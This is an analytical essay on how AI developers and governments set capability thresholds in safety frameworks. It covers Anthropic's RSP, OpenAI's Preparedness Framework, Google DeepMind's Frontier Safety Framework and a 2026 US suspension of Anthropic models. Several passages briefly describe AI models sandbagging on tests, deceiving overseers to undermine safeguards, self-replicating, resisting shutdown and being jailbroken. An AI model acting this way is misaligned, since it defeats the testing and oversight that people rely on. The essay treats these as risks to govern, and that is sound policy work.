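# Setting AI capability thresholds before knowing which capabilities matter

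## What a capability threshold is

In AI governance, a capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer or regulator names in advance as the point at which a model will require safeguards against misuse, tighter security, a pause in development, or a legal duty. A promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y" is called an if-then commitment. The reasoning is that much of the danger in a general-purpose AI model comes from what the model can do. A model that can find security holes for a hospital's network staff can also find them for people who want to extort the hospital. Ability is therefore a rough proxy for danger, and a company can test for it before anyone is harmed.

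AI companies began publishing such thresholds in 2023, in documents generally called safety frameworks. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), capability thresholds are the most common method in these frameworks for sorting risks by their possible magnitude.

### The main frameworks and their level names

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, according to the company's version list (Anthropic, 2026). Its best-known term is the AI Safety Level, or ASL. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that an ASL is a package of required protections and that the abilities that call for the package have their own names, so the term is slightly misleading. "ASL-3" refers to a set of classifiers that screen conversations,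 limits on access, and security controls. "AI R&D-4" was the name of a capability threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company dropped the system of increasing ASLs in February 2026 but kept the ASL-3 protections.

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December of that year. It graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's capacity to act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) keeps only the high and critical grades. A model is graded high if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. A model is graded critical if it opens a qualitatively new route "with no ready precedent", and it must then have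 safeguards in place during development, whether or not OpenAI ever plans to release it.

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, meaning levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. OpenAI uses "critical" only for the higher of its two grades of threshold, while Google DeepMind uses the word in its general name for a threshold.

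Also in May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Under the Seoul text, they could define those thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with such frameworks. By then, legislators had built on the same model in California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, whose Code of Practice spells out the relevant duties. As a result, some companies now keep two sets of documents. OpenAI (2026) publishes a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and treats its Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

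### The five parts of a threshold

A complete threshold has five parts: a capability, a level of that capability, the evidence that counts, the response, and the person or body that decides. The 2025 text of OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has all five and is short enough to examine part by part.

The capability is a model's ability to help develop tools and carry out operations for attacking or defending computer systems. OpenAI tracks a capability only if there is a plausible causal path from it to severe harm, tests can follow it closely, the harm was not possible with the tools of about 2021, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The capability also has a threat model, which is a specific account of how it would lead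 to harm and through whom. In this threat model, a single actor with such a model could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

For the level, OpenAI gives two conditions, and either is enough:

- A model equipped with tools can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits, of all severity levels, "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention. (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A hardened system is one whose owners have taken trouble to protect it.)
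- A model can devise and carry out a novel attack strategy against hardened targets from beginning to end when a person has given it only a high-level goal.

The next level down is High. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many", or how much protection turns a reasonably hardened target into a hardened one, so somebody has to judge which level a model has reached.

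The evidence comes from automated tests and what OpenAI calls deep dives. The automated tests run on every model that the framework covers, and for each test OpenAI sets in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. These tests are proxies, measurable tasks that stand in for the ability in the definition. If they leave doubt, the company can order deep dives, such as attacks by human experts working with the model, or studies by outside evaluators. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort that testers make to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI's testers are supposed to use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best available supporting software. The company still regards any single round of results as a lower bound on what the model could do in the world. A score doesn't settle whether a model has reached a threshold,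 because the finding also rests on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This lets the company discount a flawed test, but also leaves it room to explain away valid results.

The response at the Critical level is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This was a real commitment, but it was also a placeholder for a plan that did not yet exist. OpenAI had already described the security practices it would require at the High level, but it had written no such standard for Critical. It said in the same document that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

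After testing, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and can do so without the group's participation. The same leadership appoints the group's members. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it. Outside experts may contribute evidence or opinions, but nobody outside the company has a vote. Using this procedure, OpenAI has since named its model Astra as the first to reach the Critical cyber level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

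A document can define one of these parts precisely and barely mention another. Readers tend to focus on the level because it contains the alarming sentences, but a vividly described level commits a company to very little if the company has prepared no response to it.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit stated in terms of how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, which is what the public has reason to care about. Writing exploits is not itself a harm, and defenders do it every day. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a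 member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points.

Filling in X and Y is the difficulty. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the better tool in principle, because they state what society is prepared to accept and leave less room for motivated reasoning about it later. They also judge present estimates of AI risk to be highly unreliable, and they warn that a hard numerical limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. Their proposal is to put the two kinds of threshold in sequence. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, a map of the paths from a model's abilities to actual harm, and looks for the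 ability at which the estimated risk would pass the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit become the response. Day-to-day decisions then rest mainly on the capability threshold, since testing what a model can do is easier than estimating what the world will do with it. (Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easier still to measure but a much poorer guide, and they would use it only as an initial filter.)

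For the cyber threshold, the middle step would mean estimating how many groups want to attack critical systems, how many of them now fail for lack of skill, and how many would succeed with the model's help. The number who would succeed depends on uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with the model than without it. It also depends on things outside the model, such as how fast defenders repair their software and who has access to the model. The risk from the same ability can therefore change from year to year even if the capability threshold stays the same.

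When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies did not appear to have risk thresholds from which to derive capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework has only part of a risk threshold. It states how large a harm must be to count as severe but gives no probability, and it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The 2023 version conflated risk with capability by calling its grades "risk levels" but defining them by what a model could do. A capability threshold therefore usually includes an unwritten judgement about acceptable risk, which leaves a reader who wants to dispute the threshold with no figure to challenge.

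### Three kinds of ignorance

People who set a threshold in advance may not know which capability will matter. If they do, they may not know what level of it is dangerous. Even if they are confident about both, they may have no good way to measure whether a model has reached that level.

OpenAI admitted to two of these gaps when it published its first framework. It was unsure which capabilities matter, so it called its list of risk categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a process to look for "unknown unknowns". It was also unsure where danger begins, and called its levels "speculative". In February 2026, Anthropic had trouble with measurement, although it had named the capability, AI research, and described the level in a sentence. It concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming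 increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Ruling out a threshold means showing with enough confidence that a model has not reached it, which is often harder than showing that it has.

These gaps need different remedies. A perfect test of whether a model can write zero-day exploits for hardened systems would solve the measurement problem, but it would not show whether catastrophe becomes likely when a model can exploit five such systems or five hundred. Answering that requires better threat models and evidence from real attacks. The test would also miss other dangers, such as a large volume of ordinary attacks on badly protected targets. Catching those requires someone to watch for harms that are not on the list.

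In practice the gaps overlap. A loosely described level is also hard to test for, and a company that cannot interpret its test results may not be able to tell whether the problem is the description or the test.

### Revised, gamed and overtaken

A published threshold may stay unchanged until a model reaches it and triggers the planned response. Three other outcomes are common enough to need names.

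A threshold is *revised* when its authors change the text. A revision does not necessarily weaken the threshold. OpenAI's original Critical cyber level required exploits "across all software projects", which no finite set of tests could demonstrate. The later wording requires them in "many" hardened critical systems, a level that a model can reach sooner and that testers have some hope of checking.

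A company *games* a threshold when it follows the wording but not the purpose, for instance by choosing weak tests or by reading the definition so narrowly that no model ever qualifies. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own argument that its earlier policy gave it an incentive to do this, because declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. An incentive is not evidence that anyone acted on it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether anyone did.

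A threshold is *overtaken* when models pass it before the test or the response is ready. In August 2026, when Astra may already have reached the Critical level, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework offered.

More than one of these things can happen to the same threshold. A company whose models have overtaken a threshold has a strong reason to revise it, and a revision made under that pressure can look like gaming even when the new text is better.

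## The argument for setting thresholds in advance

Much of the case for capability thresholds comes from two texts. The first is *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then called ARC Evals. Published in the same month as Anthropic's policy, it proposed that each developer state what level of ability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would stop until those protections improved. A year later, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gave a fuller defence built around one worked example. Holden Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea. He is married to the president of Anthropic and joined the company full-time in January 2025.

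His example concerns a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no relevant expertise. A model reaches the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy) where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't deploy the model or even keep it.

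The argument for setting thresholds early has four premises. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is now can still agree on a threshold for action. Safeguards take a long time to build. A company judges better before it has a finished product waiting for release. And a public threshold can prompt other companies and governments to act.

### Agreeing on a condition

Suppose one person expects models to be able to coach a novice through making a weapon within a year, and another expects that never to happen. They will not agree on a pause today, but they might both accept a rule that developers must put strict safeguards on any model that can do it. The first expects the rule to bring safeguards soon, and the second expects it to require little more than testing. METR hoped that conditional commitments like this would win over both people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought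 it was too early to worry.

The compromise works only if the tests are accurate enough, as METR noted. When a result is unclear, the two sides disagree again, this time over the burden of proof. The worried person wants an unclear result to trigger the safeguards, while the sceptic wants evidence of danger first. METR warned that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch early signs of danger without constant false alarms. Karnofsky thought developers would probably never be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely.

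Simeon Campos, the founder of the AI safety nonprofit SaferAI, objected that the two sides would be agreeing to a line nobody had justified. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he took a threshold that referred to "the majority of people with any life sciences degree" and asked whether it would be fine if only 10 percent of them could now make a bioweapon. He argued that nobody can answer without a stated limit on risk. He wanted developers to start from a numerical limit, such as a 0.1 percent chance of killing more than 1 percent of humanity. One reply is that such estimates are unreliable, a point Koessler and colleagues also make. Campos answered that nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had few failures to learn from and got better at estimating by doing it.

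Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, acknowledged in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that the first evaluations were "extremely rough and preliminary". But he put the chance that Anthropic's ASL-3 trigger would fire before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 percent. This is probably the best answer to the complaint that nobody can name the right trigger yet, because a trigger that errs on the early side doesn't have to mark the exact point of danger. The answer relies on Christiano's stated assumption that clear signs of dangerous ability will probably come before a disaster. Another drawback is that when a trigger fires early, there is little evidence of danger to show anyone else.

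Some people thought the compromise was a mistake from the start. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post by Karnofsky, one participant recalled arguing in 2023 that AI safety advocates should ask governments directly to limit the computing power used in training. This person roughly estimated that 60 percent of the field's talent and funding had instead gone into evaluations and conditional commitments. Another replied that there had been almost no political appetite for the direct approach. Neither could show what the same effort would have achieved elsewhere.

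### The time that safeguards take

In 2024 Karnofsky identified two safeguards that a developer could not produce at short notice, resistance to jailbreaks and security for model weights. Jailbreaks are ways of phrasing a request that get a model to break its own rules, and nobody knew how to make a model reliably refuse dangerous requests without making it refuse nearly everything. The weights need security because anyone who steals them can undo the model's training to refuse. A company that starts on these problems only when a model fails a test will be late. If it names the dangerous capability in advance, it can forecast when its models will reach it, work out when to start on the safeguards, and hire people to build them.

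Setting a threshold in advance requires knowing which capability to prepare for. Karnofsky admitted that the most important risks might be ones nobody had thought of. But he argued that very different threats call for some of the same safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, so work prompted by the wrong threat is not wasted.

Experience at Anthropic made Karnofsky less sure of that example. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that weight security was not obviously the part of security to put first, and that he now better understood how hard it was to achieve against the strongest attackers. Anthropic had concentrated on a few measures for its ASL-3 standard, especially limits on how much data can leave its network. He worried that this had drawn effort away from many dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of threats.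 A safeguard can therefore be useful against many dangers and still be the wrong priority, and it will remain a priority if it is written into a threshold.

The premise about lead time still looks sound to me as far as it goes for these two safeguards.

The argument supports preparing early, but a company could do that without any trigger. Karnofsky also limited the claim to dangers that developers can prevent in advance. Harm that builds up through many small incidents may be too hard to foresee, and he thought people would do better to watch for it and react.

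### Deciding before the pressure arrives

A company should decide what would count as unsafe while it has nothing to lose from the answer. Once it has an expensive new model and a rival about to launch, it will find reasons to think the model is safe. People in this debate often describe deciding in advance as a company "binding itself to the mast", after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up before they sailed past the Sirens.

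Karnofsky now says that this was never the main idea. In his 2026 account, a threshold only had to make it embarrassing for a company to miss its own standard. But one commenter on his post reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the RSP did bind the company in advance. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and in February 2026 it dropped the implied promise to pause unilaterally.

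An early decision is also a less informed one. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* uses a thought experiment about what people in 2020 would have listed as grounds for halting AI development. The list would plausibly have included deceptive or misaligned behaviour. Models have since shown such behaviour or come close, and companies have carried on. The essay concludes that they should pause now, as if they had made the commitment. But the 2020 list may have been wrong. People may have talked themselves out of a sensible threshold, or they may have learned that some deceptive behaviour in a model is compatible with a low risk of catastrophe. The thought experiment can't distinguish between the two, and a company looking back at its own old threshold has the same difficulty.

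Another problem is that companies have an incentive to avoid a pause by not declaring a threshold crossed. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he is hardly a neutral judge. The commitment had replaced the question "should we pause?" with "has the model crossed the line?", and the same people had to answer it with the same money at stake. A promise made in advance improves the decision only if the second question leaves less room for argument than the first, which it may not if the threshold is vague.

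Even a vague threshold can create consequences for a company that ignores it. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's pause commitment did this, because releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. They also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused.

### Moving rivals and governments

METR wanted companies to try out tests and safeguards that regulators could later improve and adopt. It never expected voluntary promises to contain the risk. In 2024, Karnofsky sketched a schedule that began with more voluntary commitments over the next year or two, followed by formal industry standards and outside audits, and then regulation based on whatever had proved practical.

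Until the regulation arrives, a careful company may fall behind. METR therefore suggested that a policy could let a developer continue if reckless rivals posed an unacceptable risk, provided the developer said openly that its own work was no longer safe. Campos called this the "white knight clause" and thought it left the commitment with no force, because every developer believes it is better for the world than its competitors and so can invoke the clause. Without such a clause, though, a careful company may lose the lead to the least careful one.

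Christiano answered that RSPs made good regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had believed the opposite. Campos predicted that companies would push a weak version and that policymakers, unable to tell it from a strong one, would accept it. Later events gave each view some support. California, New York and the European Union built rules on company frameworks, but in 2026 Karnofsky did not think lawmakers had come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions.

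Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had defended RSPs in 2023, wrote in the 2026 discussion that people should now have less faith in the original plan. He wrote that his argument had always depended heavily on RSPs turning into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely.

### What lies below the lowest threshold

An if-then commitment logically implies nothing about models below its threshold, and Karnofsky's formulation makes no claim about them. Under METR's formulation, a developer also specifies the abilities that it is "prepared to handle safely" with its present protections. A company that follows METR's version is therefore claiming that models below the threshold are safe enough. In practice, any company that releases a model after finding that it crossed no threshold is acting on the same belief.

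Campos objected that RSPs went straight to a short list of abilities without arguing for it. In standard risk management, a company first sets the level of risk it will accept and then searches systematically for everything that might go wrong. He pointed to Chernobyl, where the engineers had not thought the accident possible, and complained that the policies seemed to ignore dangers arising from several abilities in combination. He had also asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew about models at the ASL-3 level, and they put the yearly chance that such a model would cause human extinction at several percent. This informal poll of acquaintances is weak evidence, but Anthropic had published no estimate of its own to compare it with.

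The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about OpenAI's 2025 framework in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The first version of the framework treated unknown dangers as a category to watch. By his reading of the second version, OpenAI will deal with an unforeseen danger by revising the document once somebody has identified it. He thinks any approach is "doomed" if it defends only against threats its authors can describe in detail.

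Christiano accepted that the word "responsible" could create a false sense of security. He thought that very good RSPs might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, but that people could still reasonably object to private companies running a 1 percent risk of extinction. Campos proposed calling the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and opening each with a statement that nobody can show them to be sufficient. These changes would be easy for a company to make and would correct the public impression, but they would not help companies find the dangers that the documents leave out.

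### Anthropic's grading of its own policy

In February 2026, Anthropic listed four hopes it had held for the RSP in 2023. It judged the first two met and the last two largely unmet.

- **An internal forcing function.** The policy was supposed to make the company treat safeguards as requirements for a launch. Anthropic counts this a success, because the need to meet its ASL-3 standard led it to build increasingly accurate classifiers that block content related to chemical and biological weapons.
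- **A race to the top.** Other companies were supposed to adopt similar policies, which might then inform laws. Anthropic counts this a success too, citing OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the laws in California, New York and Europe.
- **Consensus about risk.** When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. It reports some effect, but says that this mostly did not happen.
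- **Government coordination at the higher levels.** Some later safeguards would be too hard for one company, and Anthropic hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. It found that government action had been slow and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level.

Karnofsky's account supports the first grade and shows why it doesn't extend to every threshold. Blocking jailbreaks took work from many departments. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live products and keep them cheap to run, while other staff dealt with complaints about false alarms, decided which customers could have exemptions, and got partner companies to run the same filters. A public goal backed by the leadership kept them all working on the problem. People generally understood the next level to mean protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do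 that in time without something close to a pause, and the urgency disappeared at that level. He concluded that a target drives work when it is ambitious and achievable, and that Anthropic had based its targets on what would make the risk low, without asking whether it could reach them.

The second grade is harder to check. OpenAI published its framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published its own eight months after Anthropic. But METR had already been consulting several parties about the idea, and a British minister had spoken about it before the 2023 AI summit. Anthropic's example may well have helped, though the timing alone doesn't show how much.

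Anthropic attributes the third result to ambiguous tests, especially in biology. It had taken precautions when it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but then couldn't show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky says it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a company would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade the world. Christiano defended rough triggers on the grounds that they fire early, but the evidence that justifies one company's caution may be far too weak to persuade anyone else. This problem damages the argument for precommitment more than any of the outside criticisms do.

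On the fourth hope, Anthropic cited a RAND report's view that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. The company still thought effective government involvement was achievable as a long-term project. Less than four months later, the federal government took two of Anthropic's models off the market.

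### Deciding case by case

The alternative to a threshold is for someone with authority to look at each model and decide. In June 2026 the United States tried both approaches within two weeks.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to Reddy's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and then design a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for assessment. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* cites a clause saying the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. But it argues that a mandatory system needs a way to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the benchmark would provide one.

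On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos, for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says officials had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back. A report from Amazon of a jailbreak apparently triggered the order. Officials feared the jailbreak would give people without approval access to Fable's cyber abilities. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems.

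On 26 June the department let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had satisfied officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) records that OpenAI, also under pressure from the administration, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted.

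Acting this way has some merit. Officials could respond to a particular jailbreak within days, without having predicted it, and could use intelligence that no company has. Anthropic's own policy would have been little help, since the February revision had removed its references to cyber operations. If the danger was real, a government bound to a published list might have been unable to act.

Transformer, which accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it rested on no formal testing and no agreed threshold. With a published threshold, Anthropic would have known before the launch which findings would lead the government to act, and officials could have cited a standard when asking for a delay. The threshold could also have included conditions for ending the restriction. The official's condition was that government systems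 be better defended, which Anthropic had no power to bring about. A threshold would also have given outsiders some way to judge the government's motive. The administration was already feuding with Anthropic, and Transformer found it hard to tell concern about safety from an attempt to crush a company that officials disliked. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the concern went beyond one company, but without a common standard, outsiders could not check whether officials had treated the two companies alike.

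A threshold based only on ability would not have settled the June dispute. Everyone knew that the models had strong cyber skills, and the argument was about whether Anthropic's safeguards kept those skills from the wrong people. Karnofsky's weapons example covers that case because it also sets a standard for the safeguards, which must reliably stop a determined user. A similar threshold for cyber skills would have needed to define how easy a jailbreak must be, and how much it must unlock, before the developer has to withdraw the model.

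A threshold would not have supplied legal authority either. A Harvard Law Review essay describes the export rules as a strained fit for the order, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute.

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Keeping test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the level that counts as dangerous or to what the government will do when a model reaches it. Developers need to know both so they can have safeguards ready in time, and the public needs to know both to tell whether officials are applying the same rule to everyone.

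## Which capabilities were named and which were missed

Thresholds prepare a company only for the capabilities it has listed. The lists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind overlap a good deal, but the companies have disagreed about persuasion and cyber attacks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models caused a harm that fitted none of the three lists well, although OpenAI had described the danger in its framework.

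### How a capability gets onto a list

Choosing which capabilities to name begins with a threat model, which describes who would use the AI model, what stops them now, and which missing skill it would supply. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) then looks for the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to cause the harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes a similar search for the minimal set of "tripwires" required for any catastrophe that OpenAI could reasonably envision. Both methods can identify only the capabilities needed in scenarios that someone has thought of.

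People then judge how bad the harm would be and whether they can test for the ability. By 2025, OpenAI was drawing on its own research, academics, specialists in each field, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), and the US government. Its Safety Advisory Group approves each threat model. If a capability passes, OpenAI makes it a Tracked Category, tests for it before each covered release, and prepares safeguards.

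A capability that could contribute to severe harm but fails one of the tests for admission may become a Research Category. OpenAI then promises to work on the threat model and on better measurements, and to publish summaries where it can. The 2025 list of Research Categories had five entries:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long harmful operation without human direction
- sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests
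- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving the people or systems that oversee the model
- nuclear and radiological weapons

If a model reaches a High or Critical threshold in a Tracked Category, OpenAI must also report how it would contain the model if the model were misaligned, that is, pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

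Convenience also affects the list. In 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that its categories interact and that it had grouped some risks to work efficiently and keep the list compact. It put tests for deception under persuasion, and both self-replication and AI research under "model autonomy". When OpenAI later dropped persuasion, deception needed a new place on the list, and when it split up model autonomy, the parts ended up with different statuses.

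### OpenAI's five criteria and some hard cases

In April 2025, OpenAI published its criteria for deciding which capabilities to track, and credited part of them to Meta's framework. The risk from a capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A capability that fails any one of these is left off the tracked list. A biological attack easily meets all five, but other dangers fit less well.

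A harm that nobody has described fails the plausibility criterion, however likely it is, because nobody can trace a causal path to it. OpenAI applied this criterion unevenly. It began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate category because faster research could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences", which describes a mechanism but doesn't specify the harm. But it moved autonomous replication to the research list because the threat models for it were not mature enough. OpenAI may have treated the two differently because, as it noted, it had distinct tests for self-improvement.

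The risk from nuclear weapons is hard to measure. OpenAI moved them to the research list because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so a company cannot fully study the risk by itself. It also cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Leaving the subject to governments may be sensible, but then a government has to do the testing. Sandbagging is even harder to measure, because a model that hides its abilities can make every other test unreliable. OpenAI's answer is to find a test that overcomes it, or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities. The second option lets a company prepare for an ability it can't measure well.

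Suppose an attack on a regional hospital network killed 200 people. That would fall well short of OpenAI's severity threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would count under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was written for Californian and European law and includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI's own financial threshold is more than a hundred times higher than the one it uses for regulators. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses on catastrophes such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", so the hospital attack would probably fall outside it too.

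A risk is net new if the same actor could not have brought about the outcome at the same scale and for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. Governments ran election influence campaigns long before then, so another one would not be net new, but a campaign of the same size run by one person for a few hundred dollars would be. Whether a risk counts as net new depends on how narrowly the author describes the outcome. The fixed date is still useful, because without it a company could compare each model with the previous one and find that the new one adds very little.

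The last criterion excludes slow harms that are reversible in principle, such as persuasive models gradually changing what a population believes. Zvi Mowshowitz dislikes the criterion but accepts its rationale, that there is less need to prepare for a harm people can deal with after it starts. He objects that persuasion could convince the people affected that nothing was wrong, so they would not want to deal with it. He offers no evidence that any model can persuade people that well. But he is right that a harm can be reversible in theory and still go unreversed, and the criterion does not distinguish such harms from those people would reverse.

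### The three lists compared

The table below follows six capabilities through the three companies' frameworks. For Google DeepMind's first two versions, it relies on summaries in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). As of late July 2026, the latest version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* was 3.1, from 17 April. The Anthropic column ends with version 3.4 of the company's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

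| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Tracked since December 2023. Nuclear and radiological weapons moved to the research list in April 2025. | Separate rows for known and novel weapons in version 3.4 | Biosecurity in May 2024; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in version 3.1 |
| Cyber attacks | Tracked since December 2023 | No row in version 3.4 | On the list since May 2024 |
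| AI research | Part of "model autonomy" in 2023; a separate tracked category since April 2025 | Threshold since October 2024 | On the list since May 2024 |
| Autonomous replication | Part of "model autonomy" in 2023; on the research list since April 2025 | Threshold in 2023; only a checkpoint for further testing from October 2024; no row in version 3.4 | "Autonomy" in May 2024; no separate level in version 3.1 |
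| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked from December 2023 to April 2025; returned in 2026 in the legal document only, with no defined levels | No row in version 3.4 | Exploratory level since September 2025 |
| Misalignment | Deception tests under persuasion in 2023; sandbagging and undermining safeguards on the research list since April 2025; "loss of control" in the 2026 legal document | Separate row in version 3.4 | Deceptive alignment in February 2025; a level for stealth and situational awareness since April 2026 |

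All three companies gave autonomous replication less prominence over time. Anthropic said it had adopted its original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. By October 2024 it had decided that the abilities it first described did not call for ASL-3 protections. Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's similar move in 2025 was badly timed, because results from a new benchmark, RepliBench, had just suggested that models were close to being able to replicate on their own.

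OpenAI and Anthropic gave more prominence over time to AI research as a capability, and Google DeepMind had listed it from the start. It is an unusual entry because doing AI research is not itself a way of hurting anyone. Anthropic is concerned that automated research could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly, and Google DeepMind thinks it could reduce society's ability to manage AI risks. Both reasons are about the capability's effect on other dangers, and a similar argument could support tracking sandbagging or the ability to undermine safeguards.

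Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies read and borrow from one another. OpenAI took some of its criteria from Meta and modelled its reports on Anthropic's. When a capability appears on three lists, three groups of experts may have chosen it independently, or two may have followed the other.

### The disagreement over persuasion

When OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, it said that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm, and that many of them called for action by society as a whole, such as the laws on labelling AI-generated content that it was supporting in Florida and California. It also cited its rules against using its products for political manipulation, and promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep investigating misuse, including covert influence operations.

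Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presented the threshold as a way to put the company's existing research on manipulation into practice. A representative told reporters that the new tests included studies with human participants (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

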